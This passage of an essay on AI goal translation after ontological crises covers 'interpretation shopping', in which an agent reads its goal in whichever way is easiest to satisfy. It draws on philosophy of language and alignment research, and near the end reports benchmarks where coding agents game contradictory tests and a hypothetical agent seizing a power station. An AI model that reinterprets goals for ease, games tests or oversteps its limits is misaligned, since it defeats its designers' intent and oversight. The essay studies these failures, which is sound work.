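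Designers can prevent this by fixing the starting maps and the number of runs in advance. Anyone who has the two models can also check the result by running a longer search. Finding a translation with a lower score proves that the agent's search missed something, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it missed nothing, unless the models are small enough to search completely.

### Choosing the score

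De Blanc could have made some of the choices in his score differently without considering attainable value. One is the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the new model gives a sample a 10% chance of cracking when heated. Under one translation the prediction is 1%, and under another it is 30%. Which translation has the lower divergence depends on the direction.

| Distribution treated as true | Divergence for the 1% prediction (bits) | Divergence for the 30% prediction (bits) | Translation chosen |
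|---|---|---|---|
| The new model's own prediction | 0.208 | 0.168 | The one that predicts 30% |
| The translated prediction | 0.103 | 0.222 | The one that predicts 1% |

De Blanc treats the model's own prediction as true, which heavily penalises a translation for assigning almost no probability to an outcome that has a non-negligible probability under the model. Treating the translation's prediction as true is also reasonable, but it gives more weight to false alarms, in which the translation assigns substantial probability to an outcome that is nearly impossible under the model.

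The result also depends on how the terms are weighted, and De Blanc weights them all equally. In the corridor with a sensor that errs 1% of the time, his translation beats the one that merges the last two cells only because of the sensor terms. If the sensor terms had at most 0.3 times the weight of the transition terms, the merged translation would win, which would suit a shopper in cell 4.

A designer might also penalise complicated translations by minimising D + λK, where D is the mismatch, K is the length of the translation's description in bits, and λ is the weight on length. If one translation has a mismatch of 0.5 and takes 10 bits to describe, and another has a mismatch of 0.3 and takes 14, the longer one has the lower total only when λ is below 0.05. K also depends on the language used for the description.

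Some limit on complexity seems necessary. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study maps from a neural network's internal activity to the steps of an algorithm. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps achieved 100% accuracy in matching untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for a language task.

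Allowing only linear maps avoids this result, but networks may store some information in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the linear restriction there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. But they found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as the models trained, so simplicity gives some information about what a network has learned.

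Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can matter in practice. Mahale used a standard tool for finding circuits, the parts of a neural network that supposedly produce a certain behaviour, and ran it on one task in the language model GPT-2 small. The runs covered thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers produced the behaviour and how many components took part.

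Two combinations of settings led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour to early layers, while the next, at 28%, attributed it to late layers. Fixing the most influential setting, the measure used to evaluate circuits, reduced disagreement only to 59%. Fixing the random seed, which selected the test sentences, made almost no difference. The circuits agreed more often than random circuits of the same size, so they weren't arbitrary. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they pointed to, 27% of pairs still disagreed.

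*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a similar problem in small networks, where many different circuits passed strict causal tests perfectly and each circuit had several valid interpretations.

None of these settings involves reward, but an agent could still choose the settings that give the result it prefers. Designers therefore have to fix every setting, because fixing only the one that matters most may leave most of the disagreement in place.

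### Choosing how to choose

If the agent chooses its score, it needs a rule for choosing scores, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on. For example, designers could tell it to use the score that best reproduces how scientists translated old concepts into new theories. But someone would still have to choose the historical cases and decide how to measure the match. Attainable value could influence the choice at any of these levels.

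Designers can stop the regress at any level by fixing a rule before they or the agent know which reading it favours. The rule doesn't have to be one that everyone accepts as correct. Even an arbitrary rule is value-blind if nobody chose it for its attainable value, though the reading it selects may still be wrong.

The regress also ends if every reasonable score selects the same translation, because the choice of score then makes no difference. The silicon reading loses under any reasonable weighting, so the diamond maker needs no further rule to exclude it. Whether carbon-14 counts is more likely to depend on the score, and in that case the designers could have the agent ask them.

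A third way to stop comes from the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam argued that if our words refer to whatever makes our theories true, then almost any consistent theory is true under some interpretation, and so comes out true. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, compares this to a joke about a theorist who rejects a counterexample because he intended his words to be read in a way that allows no counterexamples. The theorist is interpretation shopping, but he chooses the reading that makes his theory true rather than the one that gives the most utility.

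When someone proposes a further constraint on interpretation, Putnam replies that a statement of the constraint is just more theory, which we can also interpret so that it is true. Lewis answers that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make a description of the constraint true.

Lewis was writing about language, but the same distinction applies to an agent's translation rule. Suppose the agent stores its rule as the sentence "choose the translation with the smallest mismatch". After an ontological crisis, it may have to decide what "mismatch" means, and it could choose the meaning that makes its goal easiest to satisfy. If the rule is instead a program that takes two sets of matrices and returns φ, the agent only has to run it.

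### Choosing the new model

An agent that chooses its new model also indirectly chooses the translation. Suppose the agent in the two rooms no longer knows which is north, and can describe them as either "here" and "there" or "older" and "newer". It doesn't know which room is older. Both models predict the same constant sensor reading, so no evidence favours either. The designers have arranged for the translation to be drawn at random, and the agent can't repeat the draw.

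With "older" and "newer", the agent expects a value of 5. With "here" and "there", it expects 10 or 9 depending on the lot, or 9.5 on average. It therefore prefers "here" and "there", although its real chance of being in the north room is one half in both cases. With a mixture instead of a lot, it would expect 5 with both models and have no reason to prefer either.

Two models can make the same testable predictions with very different internal structures, a kind of freedom that Wentworth and Lorell associate with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. But they also point out that minds seem to converge on similar concepts in practice. Babies, for instance, learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have worked out most of what the words could refer to. If capable agents converge in the same way, they may have few good models to choose from.

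Designers can also have the model chosen by a part of the agent that does not benefit from an easy goal, such as Hibbard's learner, which only explains past data and never acts. That part would still need a fixed way to choose between models that explain the data equally well.

### How much structure can settle

Quine doubted that anything settles the correct translation of a language. He imagined a translator among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that any evidence that the word means "rabbit" fits "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is one there is the other. The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words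 she translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a "yes" wouldn't settle the question.

Quine concluded that there is no correct answer. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence also fails to settle which theory in physics is right, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about physics. Quine replied that translation would remain unsettled even if we knew every fact about nature. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, accepted that several interpretations could fit, but compared them to different temperature scales, which don't make temperature any less real.

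Putnam showed that we can reinterpret words drastically without changing when whole sentences are true. In his example, which Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, set out, "cat*" refers to different things in different possible worlds:

- cherries, if there is both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree;
- cats, if there is a cat on a mat but no cherry on any tree;
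- quarks, in every other case.

With a similar definition of "mat*", the sentence "a cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the same worlds as "a cat is on a mat".

This kind of reinterpretation is harmless for an agent with a goal. If we tell the agent to put a cat on a mat, the same worlds satisfy the goal under both readings, so it has to do the same thing. Reinterpretation can be harmful when the agent changes the meaning of one word without adjusting the others. If we tell it to maximise the number of gavagai, and it takes "gavagai" to mean "rabbit part" without adjusting "number" to match, it can count thousands of gavagai in a single rabbit. Swapping the two rooms is also harmful, because it changes which states satisfy the goal.

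An older objection applies more directly to translation by structure. In 1928 M. H. A. Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the unobserved world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), any collection with the right number of things has any structure we like. This is because a relation, in the mathematical sense, is a set of groupings of those things, and every such set exists. So if we know only that some relation with a given structure holds, we know almost nothing except how many things there are.

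This objection does not defeat de Blanc's method, because the agent cannot invent the relations it compares. Each model comes with its own transition probabilities, and both models share the same actions and sensor readings, so relabelling a four-cell corridor cannot turn it into a pair of rooms.

Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two versions of Russell's view. In the first, we know only that some suitable relations exist, and Newman's criticism succeeds. In the second, we know how the relations are structured but not which object is which, which is still a great deal to know. De Blanc's agent is closer to the second version, and the tie between the two rooms is an example of what it still doesn't know.

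The result about neural networks is closer to Newman's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that philosophers had expected causal requirements to prevent such trivial matches. Sutter and colleagues' maps meet causal requirements, but if the maps are unrestricted, every network still implements every algorithm.

Lewis replied to Putnam that some things are more eligible than others to be what a word means, because they correspond to real similarities in nature. For example, "green" could mean green or "grue", which applies to green things until some future date and to blue things afterwards. Everything anyone has said so far fits both meanings, but green things have more in common than grue things do. Eligibility would likewise count against reading the diamond maker's goal as "diamond until next year, and glass from then on".

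Lewis treats eligibility as a matter of degree. The most eligible properties are the fundamental ones of physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less eligible the more steps it takes to define them in terms of these. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances eligibility with making what we say true. This standard is value-blind because a property's eligibility doesn't depend on what an agent can achieve.

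Lewis admits that the right trade-off between eligibility and truth is vague, so designers face the same problem as in choosing λ. He also expects some indeterminacy to remain. He wrote that undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view as favouring rabbits over rabbit parts.

An agent also has no direct access to what is natural. It has to judge naturalness from its new model, so if it can choose the model, it can influence which readings look natural. In the two-room world, the north room is no more natural than the south room, so eligibility gives no reason to choose one over the other.

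## What is lost when ease is ignored

A rule that ignores attainable value discards information that people routinely use to interpret requests. Someone who asks a bakery for a cake by noon probably doesn't mean a five-tier wedding cake, because the bakery couldn't make one by then. People mostly ask for what they think is feasible, so the ease of satisfying a reading can be evidence that it is the right one.

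### Ease as evidence of meaning

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this kind of reasoning helps. In its grid puzzle, a person wants one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors. A robot can help by collecting keys or unlocking doors. The person makes some moves and then gives one instruction, which may be ambiguous, such as asking for a red key when there are three.

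The program CLIPS assumes that the person has an efficient plan for both themselves and the assistant. For each gem, it calculates how likely the person would be to move as they did and give the instruction they gave if they wanted that gem. It then uses these likelihoods to infer which gem the person probably wants, a method called inverse planning.

The table gives results for 30 of these puzzles. Precision is the share of the chosen help that was right, and recall is the share of the right help that was chosen.

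| Who chooses how to help | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Human participants | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| A robot that carries out the instruction in the cheapest way | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| A robot that picks a matching key or door at random | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The robot that took the easiest way is the closest example here of an agent that picks whichever reading is easiest to satisfy, and it did little better than picking at random. CLIPS also factors in effort, but it uses the effort required by the plan the person had in mind. It starts by treating the four gems as equally likely to be the goal and doesn't favor any for being easy to reach.

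CLIPS also ignores its own past actions when it infers a person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that otherwise an assistant that hadn't moved yet could conclude from this that the person wanted something that needed no help.

Ease can even count against a reading. In *21-Month-olds understand the cooperative logic of requests* (Grosse, Moll and Tomasello, 2010), an adult asked infants for an object, such as a battery, when there were two identical ones, one right in front of her and the other out of her reach. The infants chose the distant one 49% of the time when her hands were free, but only 23% of the time when her hands were full and she couldn't easily pick up either.

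Fetching the distant object was probably more work for the infants. They still chose it more often when the adult could have picked up the near one herself, presumably because she was then less likely to be asking for the near one. The 48 infants were far from consistent, but their choices depended on the adult's situation rather than their own convenience.

### Whose expectations count

A small calculation shows what a value-blind rule can lose. Suppose an operator who knows about isotopes orders 100 blocks of diamond. She also knows that the machine has 1,000 units of energy, enough for 100 blocks of ordinary diamond or 80 of pure carbon-12. Before she gives the order, the two meanings are equally likely. If she wanted ordinary diamond, there is an 80% chance that she would ask for 100 blocks. If she wanted carbon-12, she would know that 100 was impossible, so the chance is only 10%. After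 the order, the probability that she meant ordinary diamond is:

```
(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1)  =  0.89
```

A rule that ignored feasibility would leave it at 0.5.

Defenders of value-blind rules can reply that only what she expected when she gave the order is evidence of what she meant. Suppose the machine later gets a second generator, which raises its budget to 2,000 units, enough to make 100 blocks of either kind. If it redid the calculation with the new budget, an order for 100 would be equally likely under both meanings.

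| Energy budget used to interpret the order | Ordinary diamond | Carbon-12 only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units, as the operator expected | 89% | 11% |
| 2,000 units, as the machine has now | 50% | 50% |

The second row must be a mistake, because nothing about the operator has changed. Accepting that row would also let the machine change what its orders mean by gaining or wasting energy.

The expectations of the person who set the goal count even if they were wrong. *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities* (Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) reports seven experiments which found that four- and five-year-olds understand that people act on what they expect to gain, and that these expectations can be mistaken. An alchemist who tells an agent to turn lead into gold by heating it means exactly that, although it can't be done.

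Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn a similar idea into a method. They treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in the environment the designer had in mind:

```
P(written reward | true reward, M)  ∝  exp( β · v )
```

M is the environment the designer had in mind. The written reward produces some behaviour in M, and v is the value of that behaviour under the true reward. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

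In one example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The written reward can't be used to determine whether the true reward penalises lava, because the robot would have behaved the same way on grass and dirt in either case. A separate, risk-averse planning step makes the robot avoid the lava. The robot's later surroundings and abilities don't affect the inference about the true reward, because M, the environment the reward was written for, stays fixed.

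This rule depends on v, the value the designer could expect to get, so it is not strictly value-blind. It is closer to the earlier rule that calculates attainable value for a standard budget and so passes the price test. But it doesn't favour easy readings, because it compares what the designer wrote with everything else they could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that raising the reward for every course of action does not make a reward function more probable in the inference.

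The same comparison counts against the reading on which everything is diamond, though the paper doesn't apply its method to translation. Suppose the operator could have ordered any of ten quantities. If every material counted as diamond, the machine could meet all ten orders equally easily. She would then have had no reason to prefer 100, and the chance of her ordering it would be 10%, compared with 80% under the ordinary reading.

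In an ontological crisis, the designers' expectations may not cover the question. Programmers who have never heard of neutrons have no view on how much energy it takes to sort isotopes, but they may have expected 1,000 units of energy to make about 100 blocks of diamond. That expectation holds under the six-proton reading but not under the carbon-12 reading, which gives 80 blocks, or the silicon reading, which gives 1,000. It is also a prediction of the old model, so a mismatch score can include it without a theory of what speakers intend. D may therefore already include some of the legitimate evidence from ease.

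### Differences that predictions don't reveal

Suppose an agent has to keep an original painting on a museum's wall while a perfect copy sits in storage, and the agent's sensors can't distinguish the two. A translation of the goal that counts either one as the original leaves the predicted sensor readings unchanged, so a rule that compares only those readings would allow it. The agent could then hang the copy and keep the original in storage.

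De Blanc's score would rule out this translation because it also compares hidden states, and nothing in the new model would correspond to the old state "copy on the wall". But the score can't rule out a translation that swaps the two paintings if nothing else in the models distinguishes them.

In 2013, Thomas Colthurst raised a related objection to de Blanc's paper. Suppose an agent lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. The agent learns that there are 100 positions, ten for each old one. If φ sends each new position to the old one that contains it, the new utility function is a step function. Positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, so an agent at position 90 has no reason to go further, although its goal was to get to the end. Colthurst wanted something smoother, such as a utility of x/10 at position x.

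A commenter pointed out that de Blanc's φ can be probabilistic, so the result need not be a staircase. For example, φ could send position 14 to old position 1 with probability 0.6 and old position 2 with probability 0.4, giving it a utility of 1.4. This answers most of the objection. φ can't produce exactly x/10, because position 99 would need a utility of 9.9 and an average of the old utilities can't exceed 9. It can produce x/11, which also rises all the way to the end. However, the correction shows only that a smooth reading is available, and de Blanc's score has no term that favours one.

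Colthurst's own remedy keeps φ but drops the requirement that the new utility function be U∘φ. The agent starts with a prior over utility functions, which records how plausible each one is as a goal. It then picks the most plausible function U′ such that, for every old position, the average of U′ over the new positions that φ sends there equals the old position's utility. In the line example, the linear solution is (x − 4.5)/10, which leads to the same choices as x/10 because the two differ by a constant.

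He suggests that the prior could favour three properties:

- Smoothness: states that the agent's actions can easily turn into each other should have similar utilities.
- Symmetry: if the states can be rearranged without changing how actions work, the rearrangement should leave their utilities unchanged.
- Simplicity: a short, fast program should be able to calculate the utilities.

The remedy is value-blind because it uses the content of U but not how much utility the agent could attain. It also needs φ to be value-blind. For example, if φ sent every new position to old position 9, the condition would force the average utility of the whole line up to 9.

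Preferences for smoothness and symmetry can also distort a goal. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen, so smoothness might give nitrogen some of carbon's value even though the diamond maker's goal separates the two sharply. In the world with two interchangeable rooms, symmetry would favour valuing both rooms equally, which would erase the goal of being in the north room.

Colthurst recognises that the right prior depends on what the designers want. In his example, designers make a robot risk-averse about one resource, and it later discovers another. The old utility function doesn't determine whether the robot should be risk-averse about the new resource too.

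He also doubts that an agent has to search for φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities and calculating how acceleration changes them. This would leave less room for interpretation shopping. But such evidence helps least when the new theory draws distinctions the old one lacked. Nuclear physics explains which nuclei behave chemically like carbon, but not whether someone who wanted diamonds would accept ones made from the heavier nuclei.

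### Edge cases that depend on values

Yudkowsky's comparison between carbon-14 and chimpanzees suggests that some of these questions have no factual answer. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain, including that it has a smaller frontal cortex than ours and cannot use recursive language, and still disagree about whether to care for it as we do for a person. He suggests a formal method that would translate the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and identify the unclear ones so that the agent could ask about them.

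AI safety researchers have debated whether concepts like these have true boundaries that a machine could find. One side imagines a program that learns a concept from cases people can label with certainty. The program never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it always gets at least one new case right. If its correct answers became training examples and the process never got stuck, it would eventually classify every case. The same researchers found this suspicious, because extending a concept to strange cases seems to require knowledge of human values that the program was never given.

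Surgery that turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to its molecules, would leave the dog looking healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would do no harm. To determine that the change matters for the dog but not the diamond, a program would need information about what people value in each.

One critic replied that the argument assumes every case has a correct answer, and that this assumption already supplies the missing information about values. A concept could instead leave some cases undecided. A planner asked to keep a diamond safe could then choose plans in which the diamond is clearly safe and avoid those in which it is ground to dust and reassembled. The argument's proponents acknowledge that they haven't proved such a program impossible.

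Whoever is right, the dispute is about values rather than ease. The mirror-image dog is a failure because it can't eat, no matter how easy the surgery was. So a rule may have to depend on a lot of information about what people value, but that doesn't mean it also needs information about what the agent could attain. Interpretation shopping is also hardest to detect in edge cases, because either answer looks reasonable to an outsider. If the diamond maker said that carbon-14 counted, nobody could tell from the answer alone whether it had considered the question fairly or wanted to avoid sorting isotopes.

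Leaving cases undecided has a price, because the diamond maker must then either ask its operators or use only carbon-12 and make fewer blocks.

### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Heather Douglas extended it in 2000 to earlier stages of research, such as when pathologists classify borderline rat liver slides in studies of whether dioxin causes cancer.

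The argument applies to translation because always adopting the reading with the lowest mismatch score treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the six-proton reading is 70% likely and the carbon-12 reading is 30% likely, given the evidence. If the agent makes ordinary diamond and the designers meant carbon-12, they lose the 80 blocks they could have had. If it makes carbon-12 diamond and they meant any carbon, they lose only 20. The expected loss is 0.3 × 80 = 24 blocks for ordinary diamond and 0.7 × 20 = 14 for carbon-12. The agent should make carbon-12 diamond unless it is more than 80% sure of the six-proton reading.

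Both this calculation and interpretation shopping use what the agent can achieve. The calculation finds the loss from a mistake by comparing two actions under the same meaning, while interpretation shopping compares the best results achievable under different meanings. Douglas drew a similar distinction in a later book, writing that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but are not themselves evidence that a claim is true.

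Ease can still affect the choice through the size of the losses, which is why a 10% weight on the silicon reading was enough to make the diamond maker produce silicon. One remedy is to measure each loss as a share of the most the agent could have achieved under the intended meaning. If the six-proton reading has the other 90%, the expected loss is then 10% for making diamond and 90% for making silicon. A reading no longer gains influence from being possible to satisfy a thousand times over. The difficulty of sorting isotopes still affects whether the agent makes carbon-12 diamond, which is reasonable because sorting them guards against a mistake, but it doesn't affect how likely the agent thinks each reading is.

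Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. The separated design makes the same division when the interpreter reports how likely each reading is and the planner weighs the losses. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that settling on a probability is also a decision about whether the evidence is strong enough. Designers likewise have to decide when the interpreter stops searching and which readings it leaves out. They can consider how harmful mistakes would be when they set those limits, provided they do so before anyone knows which reading will be easy to satisfy.

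### Goals that cannot be met

A rule that ignores ease may give the agent a goal it cannot achieve, like the alchemist's, because the most faithful reading may be impossible to satisfy. An agent that picks the easiest reading avoids this problem whenever any reading is feasible.

The consequences depend on whether the goal allows partial success. Suppose the operator's order for 100 blocks turns out to mean carbon-12. If partial success counts, the machine can make 80 and report the shortfall. If only the full 100 counts, every ordinary plan is worth nothing, so a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of success, such as seizing a neighbour's power station, becomes the best one available. AIXI-atomic has a similar problem, since it bases all its decisions on universes it considers very unlikely.

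Designers can reduce this danger by telling the agent to stop and ask when the value it can attain is below some minimum. The agent then uses attainable value to decide whether to act, but not what its goal means. Designers can also set a limit on the mismatch score in advance, so that the agent reports that no reading fits instead of adopting the least bad one.

Current AI agents often attempt tasks they can't complete. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could solve and removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. They told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. Depending on the model, agents still went ahead with 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average from 54.6% to 17.5%. These tasks were impossible because tools were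 missing, not because a goal had lost its meaning.

Agents may also satisfy a different goal without admitting it. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents tasks whose written instructions contradicted the tests of the finished code. They told the agents to put the instructions first, so an agent could pass the tests only by violating the instructions. In one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. This fell to 9% when it could flag a problem and stop. That option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, so it isn't enough for every model.

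An agent that can stop might also declare a goal impossible when it is only hard. Requiring proof that the goal is impossible would help, and *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) shows how this could work for coding tasks. One agent writes a formal specification from the task description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into the same formal language. A third connects the two, and the proof checker Lean then verifies that no program could satisfy both.

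Writing the specification blind helps because its writer can't adjust the meaning of the task to make the tests pass. SpecGuard, using GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, proved a conflict in 51.1% of cases and wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1%. The same model missed 39.8% when simply asked to judge the tasks. However, SpecGuard raised false alarms on 6.0% of sound tasks, compared with 2.3% for the model alone, and gave no verdict on 34.9% of the corrupted ones.

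A value-blind interpreter could likewise fix its reading first and then require a proof of impossibility before the agent gave up. Proofs about the physical world would be much harder to find than proofs about short programs, and they would also depend on the translation being right. When Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of their certificates by hand, they judged 52 faithful to the original task. In the other eight, Lean had correctly verified a proof about the wrong specification. A diamond maker that had mistranslated "carbon" could similarly prove that diamond was impossible to make.
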